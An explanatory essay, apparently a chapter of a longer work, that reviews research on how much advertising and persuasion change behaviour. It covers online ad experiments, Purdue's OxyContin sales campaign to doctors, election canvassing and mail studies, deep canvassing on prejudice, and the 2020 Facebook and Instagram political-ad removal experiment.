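On Facebook, people who see an advertisement can already differ greatly from those who don't. Facebook auctions each advertising slot and gives an advertiser's bid more weight if it predicts that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as make a purchase. People who use Facebook a lot also see more advertisements, and they tend to do more of everything else online, including shopping.

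*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 experiments from 2015 to test whether statistical corrections could remove the differences between users who see an advertisement and users who do not. Users in the control group saw whichever advertisement had come second in the auction, as they would have if the campaign had never run. The researchers then tried to reproduce the experimental results without the control group, by comparing users who had seen the campaign with similar users who had been eligible to see it but had not. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Most errors made the advertising look more effective than it was, but some made it look less effective.

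The larger test, *Close Enough?*, gave the corrections a better chance. Gordon and colleagues had 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, and machine-learning models that predicted both who would see an advertisement and who would buy. The September 2022 version breaks the results down by how close the measured action was to a sale:

| Action measured | Median increase in the experiments | Median effect on people who saw the ads | Median error of the better correction |
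|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page, searching | 29% | 0.3 percentage points | 115 points |
| Adding an item to a basket, starting to check out | 18% | 0.1 percentage points | 103 points |
| Buying, registering, opening an app | 5% | 0.02 percentage points | 57 points |

The last row differs slightly from the 6% and 62 points given earlier, which come from the published version.

The corrections usually reduced the error compared with making no adjustment. They performed worst for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, such as by visiting its website. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Even Facebook, which has more information than outside advertisers, does not keep a full record of each auction, so nobody can later reconstruct why one person saw an advertisement and another did not.

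### What online advertisements typically achieve

The Facebook experiments are also some of the best evidence on the effect of online advertising, because the researchers chose them at random from the platform's large American experiments, not for their results. For purchases, registrations and app launches, the median campaign changed the behaviour of about 2 in every 10,000 people who saw it. About 60% of these results were statistically significant. Many of the others may reflect real effects that were too small to detect, as a quarter of the experiments could not reliably detect even a 10% increase.

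Google's display advertisements, which appear on about two million other websites, have effects of a similar size. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments with an average of 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) by 8%. Of the 184 experiments that measured conversions, 53 found a statistically significant increase, while chance alone would have produced about five.

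Counting visits overstates a campaign's commercial effect. When a campaign brought in 10% more visitors, the number of people who converted typically rose by only about 6%, because the extra visitors were less interested in buying than the usual ones. In the four weeks after a campaign, the gain in visitors grew by a further 6% on average, but the median campaign had no further gain. In about a third of campaigns, part of the gain disappeared, which suggests that some advertisements had brought forward visits that people would have made later.

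These advertisers may not be representative, because they chose to run experiments and those at Google had medium or large budgets. The Google figures may also be too low, because Johnson and colleagues could not link a person's phone to their computer. Someone who saw an advertisement on one and bought the product on the other would have counted as unaffected.

The percentages compare a whole campaign with no campaign, and only among people who saw the ads, so they aren't comparable with the television elasticities either. An 8% increase in online conversions therefore doesn't show that an online advertisement is more persuasive than a television commercial.

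### Matching advertisements to personality

An advertiser might get larger effects by adapting the message to each person. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz and colleagues, reports three field studies on Facebook, which reached more than 3.5 million people in total. The researchers used the pages people had "liked" to infer how extraverted or how open to new experiences they were, then showed them advertisements that either matched or did not match their personality. Matching produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

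However, very few people bought anything. In the largest study, a beauty retailer advertised to about 3.1 million women and made 390 sales, or about one for every 8,000 women. If half of them had seen a matching advertisement and half a mismatched one, a 50% advantage would mean about 15 sales per 100,000 women instead of 10. Those 5 extra sales could still be valuable to the retailer, since a better-matched advertisement need not cost more to show.

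Whether the matching caused the difference is also uncertain. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the studies had not randomly assigned individual people to advertisements. The researchers chose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's delivery system determined who in that audience saw it. The introverts who saw the advertisement for introverts may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the one for extraverts, for example in age or in how likely they were to buy.

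Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their reply has some support, because each advertisement did better with the audience it was meant for. If the system had simply found keener buyers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both introverts and extraverts. But the system can learn separately which users respond to each advertisement in each audience, so optimisation could still explain the results. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people with the same inferred personality to one advertisement or the other.

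Evidence on political messages is also mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no demonstrable advantage for customised messages over a single generic one, but *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports an advantage for advertisements matched to personality.

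## How marketing to doctors spread OxyContin

Each doctor chooses prescription drugs for many patients, so a drug company can reach a large market by persuading a small number of doctors. The American company Purdue Pharma did this with OxyContin, a strong painkiller it launched in 1996.

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid that acts like morphine. Each tablet releases its dose slowly over 12 hours, so it holds more oxycodone than an ordinary pill. People who crushed or dissolved a tablet got the whole dose at once, which gave them an intense high. Doctors had mostly reserved strong opioids for patients who had cancer or were dying, but Purdue also wanted them to prescribe OxyContin for common conditions such as arthritis and injuries.

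### Purdue's sales campaign

GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that Purdue went from 318 sales positions in 1996 to 767 in 2002. A partner company, Abbott Laboratories, supplied at least 300 more representatives. Each Purdue representative had a list of 105 to 140 doctors and visited each one every three or four weeks. By 2000, these lists covered 70,500 to 94,000 doctors, about twice as many as in 1996. In 2001, the average representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a sales bonus of $71,500.

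Purdue paid for more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to attend conferences, usually at resorts, where it recruited and trained speakers to talk to their colleagues about opioids. It funded over 20,000 educational programmes about pain. Purdue spent roughly 6 to 12 times as much on promoting OxyContin in its first six years as it had spent on promoting MS Contin, its older morphine tablet, in that drug's first six years.

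Doctors' fear of addiction was the main obstacle to selling OxyContin. In a video that Purdue began sending to doctors in 1998, a physician said that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that nobody had substantiated this figure. Purdue's marketing materials relied heavily on a 100-word letter published in a medical journal in 1980.

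OxyContin prescriptions rose from 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2002, and annual sales from $45 million to $1.5 billion. This growth doesn't prove that the marketing worked, because medical organisations were also urging doctors to treat pain more actively, and other opioids were spreading beyond cancer care. Pain unrelated to cancer accounted for 46% of prescriptions for a rival drug, Duragesic, in 1997 and 72% in 2002.

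### Five states with a special prescription form

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found a natural experiment that could separate OxyContin's effect from these national trends. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe OxyContin and similarly controlled drugs on a form with three copies. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and a state agency used the third to look for suspicious prescribing. All five "triplicate states" had adopted the rule by 1988, so they were not reacting to OxyContin.

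Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue ran focus groups before the launch, and few of the doctors from triplicate states expected ever to prescribe OxyContin. The report on the focus groups recommended that the company promote the drug only in other states.

Alpert and colleagues obtained this report through public records requests, but they had no state-level figures for Purdue's early marketing. The earliest spending data they could use were from 2013 to 2016, when Purdue's payments and gifts to doctors were 44% to 71% higher per resident in non-triplicate states than in triplicate states. The claim that Purdue marketed less in triplicate states at the launch is therefore an inference from its plans and its later spending.

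In 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. But the two groups received nearly identical amounts of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that did not require the form. A general reluctance to prescribe opioids among doctors in the triplicate states therefore does not explain the difference.

Overdose deaths also diverged. Before 1996, the triplicate states had a higher death rate, and the rates in the two groups were following similar trends. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had overtaken them. Alpert and colleagues measured the effect by difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group's death rate had changed since 1991–1995. The table gives the extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year in the states without the form:

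| Period | Simple comparison | Adjusted for population | Adjusted for population and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The population adjustment accounts for differences in age, race, education and number of residents. It reduces the estimate for the last period by a third, but the effect is still large. The unadjusted results imply that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had been triplicate states when OxyContin arrived.

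Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, so Alpert and colleagues also compared them with the four largest other states and found an even wider gap. The gap also appeared when they compared only big-city counties, and it remained after they controlled for unemployment and later drug policies. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern, which counts against a general rise in despair as the explanation. No other combination of five states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

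Many of the later deaths involved other drugs. In 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse, and many users switched to heroin. Dealers later mixed the heroin with fentanyl, an even stronger opioid. States that had received more OxyContin later had more deaths from heroin and fentanyl too.

### How much was due to marketing

In 1996, only doctors in the triplicate states had to use the form, and Purdue had less reason to send representatives to those states than to others. Either difference could have reduced prescribing.

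To test whether the form had created a lasting habit of caution, Alpert and colleagues looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had abolished their triplicate forms in 1994. In 1995, doctors there still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. If the habit had lasted, these two states should also have escaped the worst of the epidemic. Instead, OxyContin use became much higher than in the triplicate states, and overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the form.

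The five triplicate states had dropped the form by 2004, yet their overdose deaths continued to grow more slowly than in other states. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause of this gap. Purdue's representatives concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so states where doctors had prescribed fewer opioids at the start continued to get fewer visits.

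This is good evidence that a form already abolished by 1996 gave no lasting protection, but weaker evidence about the years when the form was in force. In 2001, 42% of California's doctors had not ordered any triplicate forms, so a sales visit could not have led them to prescribe OxyContin unless they ordered some first. OxyContin might have sold poorly in California even if Purdue had marketed it just as heavily there. The form may also have protected the state by keeping doctors from getting used to OxyContin while its risks were least known. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the form and the marketing, and cannot separate the two.

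A second natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing places within the same state. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2025) relies on Purdue's plan to market OxyContin first for cancer patients and then for other patients in the same areas. Places with higher cancer death rates in 1996 should therefore have had more early marketing. A cancer death rate one standard deviation higher led to 0.75 more opioid doses per person by 2012, or 51% of the average before the epidemic. It also raised deaths from prescription opioids by 101% of their earlier average.

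Cancer deaths had not predicted drug deaths before OxyContin arrived, and cancer deaths from 1976 did not predict opioid deaths in the following decades. A state's prescription form cannot explain differences within that state. But cancer deaths measure marketing only indirectly. Doctors with many cancer patients were also more used to opioids, and some might have begun prescribing them for other pain without a visit from a Purdue sales representative.

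OxyContin's share of the blame for the national epidemic is even less certain. Alpert and colleagues extrapolated from the differences between states to a country without OxyContin and estimated that the drug explains 79% of the rise in overdose deaths since 1996. Kaestner (2023), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, argued that their evidence is "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug and its marketing probably caused some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. The extrapolation is the weakest part of Alpert's study because no state was without OxyContin, but the gap between the two groups of states does not depend on it.

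### Why a visit to a doctor can be profitable

Sales visits to doctors were common before OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues cite studies by Agha and Zeltzer and by Carey, Lieber and Miller as evidence that these visits increase prescribing. According to the GAO, American drug companies devoted 29% of their promotional spending to visits to doctors in 2001, 55% to free samples that representatives left with doctors, and 14% to advertising to patients.

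Richard Sackler, a Purdue director, testified that sales representatives were the main way the company promoted its opioids. Purdue also set up a website about pain, sent doctors videos for their waiting rooms and offered coupons for a free first prescription. It told GAO that it did not give out free samples of OxyContin or advertise the drug to patients.

One likely reason this was profitable is that a single extra prescription brought in more than twice a representative's pay for a visit. By GAO's figures, a representative making 35 visits a week for 50 weeks, or 1,750 a year, earned about $72 a visit at the average pay in 2001, while OxyContin sales that year came to about $190 per prescription. The company also had to cover travel, manufacturing and other costs, but a patient with lasting pain would need many prescriptions. The median grocery brand, by contrast, lost most of each extra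 dollar it spent on television advertising.

### Why this campaign had such a large effect

Purdue had detailed data on what individual doctors prescribed, so it could choose which ones to visit. In its early budget plans, it told representatives to focus on the top 10% to 30% of prescribers. They could return every few weeks to the doctors who would bring in the most sales, whereas a television advertiser pays to reach many people who will never buy the product.

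Doctors also heard Purdue's message from sources they had reason to trust. *Pills and the damage done* describes all-expenses-paid seminars where supposedly independent pain specialists encouraged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia" and prescribe opioids for more conditions. Purdue also helped fund pain education by the organisation that accredits American hospitals, and that organisation let Purdue distribute teaching materials. Even the FDA-approved label said the tablet's slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse.

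Doctors could not easily discover that these reassurances were wrong. Pain relief is obvious within hours, but addiction can take much longer to develop, and patients may hide it. FDA officials told GAO that they had not foreseen widespread crushing and injecting of the tablets. Yet according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, it was already known in 1996 that crushing a tablet made 68% of its oxycodone extractable.

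Regulators were slow to correct the message. The FDA had 39 staff positions for overseeing all drug promotion and received about 34,000 promotional items in 2001. Purdue did not submit its 1998 video to the FDA, though the rules required it, and the FDA did not review a later version until October 2002, after GAO asked about it. The FDA strengthened OxyContin's label in 2001, but by then doctors were writing about 7 million prescriptions a year for the drug. In 2007, Purdue paid about $600 million over its misleading marketing, and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

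Van Zee (2009), in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*, cites randomised trials in which OxyContin worked about as well as ordinary oxycodone taken four times a day, so better pain relief does not explain its success. Opioids can cause dependence, and a dependent patient wants more of the drug whether or not anyone advertises it. The effect of most advertising fades, but one successful sales visit to a doctor could lead to years of prescriptions.

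The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive the visits were. A doctor who believed one false claim could start a patient on a drug that led to addiction and, years later, to a fatal dose of heroin. The 2.5-fold difference in supply also includes repeat prescriptions for patients who had become dependent, so it doesn't measure how many doctors Purdue persuaded.

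## Canvassing, phone calls and mail in elections

Election campaigns also send people to make their case in person, but a canvasser usually talks to a stranger only once, whereas Purdue's representatives could return to the same doctor every few weeks. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. They concluded that contact from a campaign changes almost nobody's choice of candidate in general elections, where a Democrat usually faces a Republican.

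### Forty earlier studies

Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, canvassing or advertising affected people's choice or opinion of a candidate. They began with a list from an earlier article, then wrote to academic mailing lists and to most of the researchers to ask what was missing. Most of the studies were randomised experiments, and in all of them real campaigns had chosen which voters to contact.

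Where they could, Kalla and Broockman used the effect on people the campaign had reached. They ignored effects on subgroups that researchers chose after seeing the results, since some subgroup will usually show an effect by chance. Through enquiries, they also learned of at least five experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up.

In the last two months before a general election, campaigns changed about one vote for every 800 people they contacted. The largest effect the data allowed was one vote for every 175 people. Some experiments randomised whole precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. Their average effect on the official results was −0.02 percentage points, so inaccurate survey answers do not explain why the measured effects were so small.

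The evidence on personal contact was much weaker. Eight studies of canvassing and phone calls found an average effect of −2 points (standard error 1.7), which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1.

### Nine studies at the door

Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an affiliate of the American labour federation AFL-CIO. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it.

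Canvassing experiments are often imprecise because most people don't answer the door. To avoid this problem, Working America first invited voters by mail to take online surveys, which covered many topics so that voters would not connect them with the canvass. It then sent canvassers to the people who had responded. Each household was randomly assigned to hear the election message or a placebo message. The two scripts were identical until the canvasser had confirmed who was at the door, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had answered. If one voter in five answers, this method needs about a fifth as many voters for the same precision as a comparison that includes everyone.

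Both groups later took follow-up surveys for gift cards. Kalla and Broockman combined each person's voting intention and opinions of the candidates into one index, measured in standard deviations. In an evenly divided election, 1 percentage point of vote share is 0.02 standard deviations, so, for example, they treated an effect of 0.06 standard deviations as 3 points.

Two of the nine studies compared voters the canvassers had reached with voters they had not, using difference-in-differences rather than random assignment. They relied on five surveys from the final weeks of the 2016 campaign.

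The new studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold. When they are included, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Kalla and Broockman treat this as zero, but a small effect remains possible. If the true effect were 1.66 points, a campaign that spoke to a fifth of all voters would add about a third of a point to its candidate's vote share, which could decide a very close race.

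Bad canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. But many voters seem to have forgotten its 2016 visits. In an election-day survey in Kalla and Broockman's online appendix, only 38% of the people Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person contact from a campaign, compared with 24% of other voters.

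### Party labels and what voters already know

A campaign can try to tell voters something new or make something they already know seem more important. Kalla and Broockman argue that both are difficult near the end of a general election. By then, voters have had weeks of news coverage and have kept whatever information they care about. They have also heard from both sides, so another reminder does little to change which issues seem important to them.

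Most voters can also use the party label beside each candidate's name to judge who is likely to share their views. Fewer and fewer Americans disagree with their own party on major issues, so learning more about the candidates usually gives voters another reason to vote as they already intended.

If this explanation is right, campaigns should persuade more people when the ballot has no party labels to guide them. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in two such cases. The average was about 3 points for ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposal, and roughly 4 for primaries, in which voters choose among candidates of the same party. Most of these contests were competitive, so competition alone does not make voters impossible to persuade. But some of the primary estimates are very imprecise. For a county commission candidate who knocked on doors herself, the estimate is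 42 points with a standard error of 19.

A randomised experiment in North Carolina in 2016 provided a closer comparison. Working America's canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about the governor's race and the nonpartisan state Supreme Court race. The leaflets raised support by about 9 points in the court race and 3 or 4 points in the governor's race. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Some people may also have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

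An Italian experiment also fits the explanation. In *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*, Cantoni and Pons randomly assigned 26,000 voters to be visited by a city council candidate, another canvasser or no one. Candidates won extra votes in the precincts they canvassed, but they took these votes only from other candidates on their own list.

Canvassing can fail or backfire even without a party label. After the 2016 election, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues sent canvassers to voters in Broome County, New York, with gentle arguments for or against campaign finance reform (*Pounding the Pavement*, 2026). The arguments against reform may have strengthened support for it. Hearing an argument against their own view also made people consider the issue more important, an effect still detectable four to seven months later.

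### Early contact that fades

General-election campaigns often do persuade people if they contact them months before the vote. Kalla and Broockman found that these effects faded, and that the same methods usually stopped working as election day approached. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

| Contact | Soon after early contact | Same voters, later | Same method used late |
|---|---|---|---|
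| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislative election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically significant. The late result for Ohio comes from one of the studies without random assignment.

During the same visits in Ohio, the canvassers also discussed the presidential race, but they moved support in that race by only about half a point. Voters knew much more about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton than about the Senate candidates, so they had less to learn.

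A much larger experiment did find an early effect in a presidential race. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) describes how Barack Obama's re-election campaign tested volunteer phone calls in January and February 2012. The campaign grouped 750,000 voters in 19 states into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one member of each pair to call. Volunteers tried about 345,000 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. Two to five days after each attempt, a survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment tried to interview both members of the pair.

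Among voters who named a candidate, 48.1% of the treatment group chose Obama over Mitt Romney, compared with 46.0% of the control group. Only 38% of survey respondents in the treatment group had received a call, so the effect on those reached was 5.3 percentage points (standard error 2.1).

Six to ten weeks later the estimate was still 5.0 points, but its standard error was 4.3 because only 2,575 people answered the follow-up survey. At 12 to 16 weeks the estimate was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 4.1. Nickerson concludes that about 80% of the effect lasted for at least six weeks and later disappeared. The estimates are consistent with that conclusion but too imprecise to show when the effect faded. Republicans were still choosing their candidate when the calls took place, and Nickerson acknowledges that the people Obama's volunteers won over may have returned to their usual party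 by November.

### Costly searches for persuadable voters

Kalla and Broockman found three possible exceptions close to a general election. In each, a campaign had searched hard for persuadable voters and was opposing an unusual candidate.

In Oregon in 2008, Rogers and Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights and surveyed voters to find people who shared its view. Many of them did not realise that their Republican senator often disagreed. The group mailed them information about the senator's record, which moved the vote by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.6). Most campaigns could not use this method widely, because most voters don't answer surveys.

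In North Carolina, the leaflet about the governor's race attacked the Republican governor for supporting an unpopular law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The first experiment suggested that the leaflet won over black voters but put off white voters, so Working America removed many white voters from its list.

Working America also adjusted its list in Ohio after an experiment there found no effect on the presidential race. Its later canvassing appeared to move the presidential vote by 2.75 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.2). Trump had taken many positions at odds with his party's, and the canvassers emphasised economic issues that Clinton's campaign had neglected. But the study behind this estimate did not use random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that any of the three results could be a fluke.

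If the effects are real, they could justify the cost of the search. Kalla and Broockman point out in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates* that persuading an opponent to switch adds two votes to a candidate's lead, while getting a supporter to vote adds at most one.

### Whether rival campaigns cancel each other out

Researchers in the mid-twentieth century also concluded that campaigns had minimal effects. Critics replied that opposing campaigns might each win over many voters but cancel each other out.

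In an experiment that randomises individual voters, the other party's response does not hide the effect of canvassing. Suppose visits from Democratic canvassers raise the party's support by 3 points, and the Republicans respond by sending mail. The Republicans don't know which voters are in the control group, so their mail reaches both groups equally. The mail may lower Democratic support in both groups, but the 3-point difference between them should remain. If there is no difference, the visits had no average effect.

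This argument applies only to the effect of one more contact, not to what would happen if one campaign stopped entirely while its opponent continued.

Another visit may have had no effect because voters had already received so many messages, but Kalla and Broockman have some evidence against this. Only about a quarter of respondents to their election-day survey recalled any in-person contact, and the average effect was also close to zero in uncompetitive races, where there is usually less campaigning. But 93% recalled television advertisements, and many effects too small to detect could add up. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party could measure the total effect by randomly choosing which districts to campaign in or which strategy to use in each.

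### Messages about Trump and Biden in 2020

Campaigns may fail to persuade voters because voters are loyal to their party whatever they hear, or because they already know most of what campaigns tell them. The 2020 presidential election helped to distinguish these explanations, because voters knew much less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been president for almost four years. If party loyalty were the obstacle, messages about both men should have failed.

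For *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people. Messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump. Broockman told The Ringer in 2024 that they had tested hundreds of messages about Trump and that none had worked. People who read criticism of Trump on an issue rated him lower on that issue, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed.

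Messages with specific facts also worked better than vague ones, and much of the effect came from people who crossed party lines. These results favour the second explanation. A party label may matter mainly because voters can get a good idea of a candidate's views from it before the campaign tells them anything. But participants answered questions immediately after seeing a message, so the experiments are better evidence of why effects vary than of how many votes a campaign could win.

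### A nationwide canvass in France

A far larger canvassing experiment took place in France in 2012, when about 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate for president. Pons (2018, *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*) randomised which precincts the volunteers were supposed to visit and measured the effect in the official vote counts.

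According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, canvassers' visits raised Hollande's share of the vote by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 points in the second but had no effect on turnout. Most of his gain came from the right-wing candidates Nicolas Sarkozy and Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, so the canvassers appear to have persuaded people who would have voted anyway.

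Volunteers visited only a small fraction of French homes, so the national effect was much smaller. Pons estimates that the campaign accounted for a quarter of Hollande's 3.2-point lead in the second round, or 0.8 points. It would therefore have raised his share of the vote by 0.4 points, to 51.6%.

Volunteers kept to the randomised list in only 791 of the 3,260 territories into which Pons had divided the country, and the estimates above come from those territories. Across all 3,260, Pons found no significant effect on any outcome. Including territories where volunteers ignored the list inevitably dilutes the estimates, because the experiment cannot measure the effect of visits there. But if volunteers tended to follow the list when it happened to send them to promising precincts, the estimates from the 791 territories would be too high.

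The effect also shrank, to 0.94 points in the first round of the parliamentary elections a month later, 0.73 in the second round, and 0.37 in the 2014 European election. J-PAL describes the impact as largely persistent. Some people the canvassers won over to Hollande may have had no interest in other Socialist candidates, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds about him.

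Party labels alone cannot explain why canvassing worked better in France than in the United States, since French voters also knew which parties Hollande and Sarkozy belonged to. Novelty may have helped. Pons said in an interview with the American Economic Association that people were very surprised to find a canvasser at the door and that the conversations usually lasted three to five minutes.

French voters may also have been more open to persuasion. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) found, in surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, that 17% to 29% of voters made up their minds in the final two months. According to *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023), far fewer voters changed their minds that late in the United States than in the other countries. The near-zero American average may therefore be a poor guide to elections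 elsewhere.

### Longer conversations about prejudice

Some canvassers have changed people's attitudes for months by having longer conversations with them. In this method, called deep canvassing, they ask people about emotionally important experiences related to the issue and listen without judging. Many also tell a story of their own.

In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published a field experiment in which conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The campaign agency Blue State reports that attitudes improved more than Americans' average feelings towards gay men and lesbians did between 1998 and 2012.

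Kalla and Broockman then ran three more field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In one experiment, they randomly assigned whether conversations about immigrants included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories. Conversations with the exchange reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, while otherwise identical conversations without it had no detectable effect. This makes it less likely that people were just giving the answers they thought the canvassers wanted, because the shorter version would have made those answers just as obvious.

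The exchange combined listening and telling stories, and many campaigners believed that listening was essential because it makes people less defensive. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the two separately in ten-minute video conversations. Nearly 1,500 Americans took part (BFHU, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, 2025). The stories changed people's minds. Good listening made people trust the speaker more but did not make the speaker more persuasive. Listening could still be useful on a doorstep if it keeps people talking long enough to hear the story. The experiment could not test this because its participants had already agreed to a conversation.

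Attitudes towards a group of people may be easier to change than a vote for president. The prejudice experiments did not take place in the last weeks of an election campaign, when two parties are competing for voters' support, and the researchers measured survey answers, not votes.

In 2020 the activist network People's Action tried deep canvassing by phone in the presidential race, using a script that combined personal stories with a positive account of Biden. Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) reported an average swing to Biden of 3.1 points, and 5.0 among independents. Common Dreams' *Groundbreaking Study Shows 'Deep Listening' Over 100 Times More Effective* (2020) compared the result with a typical effect close to zero, which makes almost any gain look enormous. Both reports appeared in mid-September, so they could not show whether the effect lasted until November.

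## Political advertising on television and social media

Most of the canvassing experiments measured the effect of one more contact on voters who had already heard from both sides. In the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign, academics and Meta instead removed all political ads for some users on either Facebook or Instagram, both of which Meta owns. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

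### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to a wider research project, and 75,276 completed the first survey. The ad experiment included 36,906 of them, along with 25,925 Instagram users. It ran from 24 September to 3 November 2020.

On Facebook, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw no political ads. The second saw none of the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as a list of past donors or visitors to a campaign's website. The third was a control group, whose feed did not change. The Instagram experiment had only a group that saw no political ads and a control group. Meta replaced the removed ads with others, so everyone saw as many ads as before. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about advertising. Meta paid for the research, but the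 academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

The average person in the Facebook control group saw 23 political ads a week, although half saw about nine or fewer. Among the presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Most of these ads reached people who already supported the party behind them, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

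The researchers chose nine main outcomes in advance, including political knowledge, hostility towards the other party, trust in the election, opinion of Donald Trump, turnout and vote. After a correction for the number of tests, removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of them. The 95% confidence intervals exclude effects above 0.024 standard deviations on opinion of Trump, and above 0.043 on knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election and political participation. By comparison, college graduates scored higher on political knowledge than other people by 0.67 standard deviations.

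The results for votes are less conclusive. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, so the average score is Trump's lead among the participants. Removing all political ads from either platform changed that lead by no more than 2.7 percentage points, which would still be enough to decide many elections, and changed self-reported turnout by no more than 0.7 points. (The article prints these limits as 0.027 and 0.0069 percentage points, but they must be fractions of 1, because a sample of this size could not give such precise results.)

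The overall result could also hide effects that cancel out. If Democratic ads won votes among Democrats and Republican ads won votes among Republicans, removing both would leave Trump's lead about the same. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated how the Facebook ads affected each party's own supporters:

| Effect of seeing all the ads instead of none | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
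|---|---|---|
| Biden's lead among Democrats | 2.3 points | −0.4 to 4.9 |
| Trump's lead among Republicans | 1.3 points | −2.1 to 4.6 |
| Own candidate's lead, both parties | 2.0 points | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Turnout in official records, both parties | −0.9 points | −3.2 to 1.3 |
| Donations in official records, both parties | $0.96 | −$1.16 to $3.07 |

These results rule out a gain of more than about 4 points in a candidate's lead among the party's supporters, but not a gain of 1 or 2 points.

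Such a gain would be cheap for a campaign, because over the six weeks the average user saw only about $1.39 more in advertising for their own party's presidential candidate than for the opponent. If the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval, $1,000 of this advertising would have added 30 votes to a candidate's lead, or brought in $2,208 in donations. Like the online ads for retailers, these ads could have been profitable even though the experiment could not detect their effect.

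Earlier field experiments with online political ads were mostly less precise. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised experiment in Florida in which ads supporting Democrats appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on precinct vote share. Allcott and colleagues converted that result and their own into votes per 1,000 ads. Their estimate was 0.35, with a standard error of 0.20, and the standard error for the Florida study was about 40 times as large.

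The 2020 experiment measured the total effect of six weeks of advertising on one platform, rather than the effect of one extra ad. But its participants were volunteers, and they could still see political ads on television and elsewhere. Ads might have had a larger effect earlier in the campaign, or in an election where voters knew less about the candidates.

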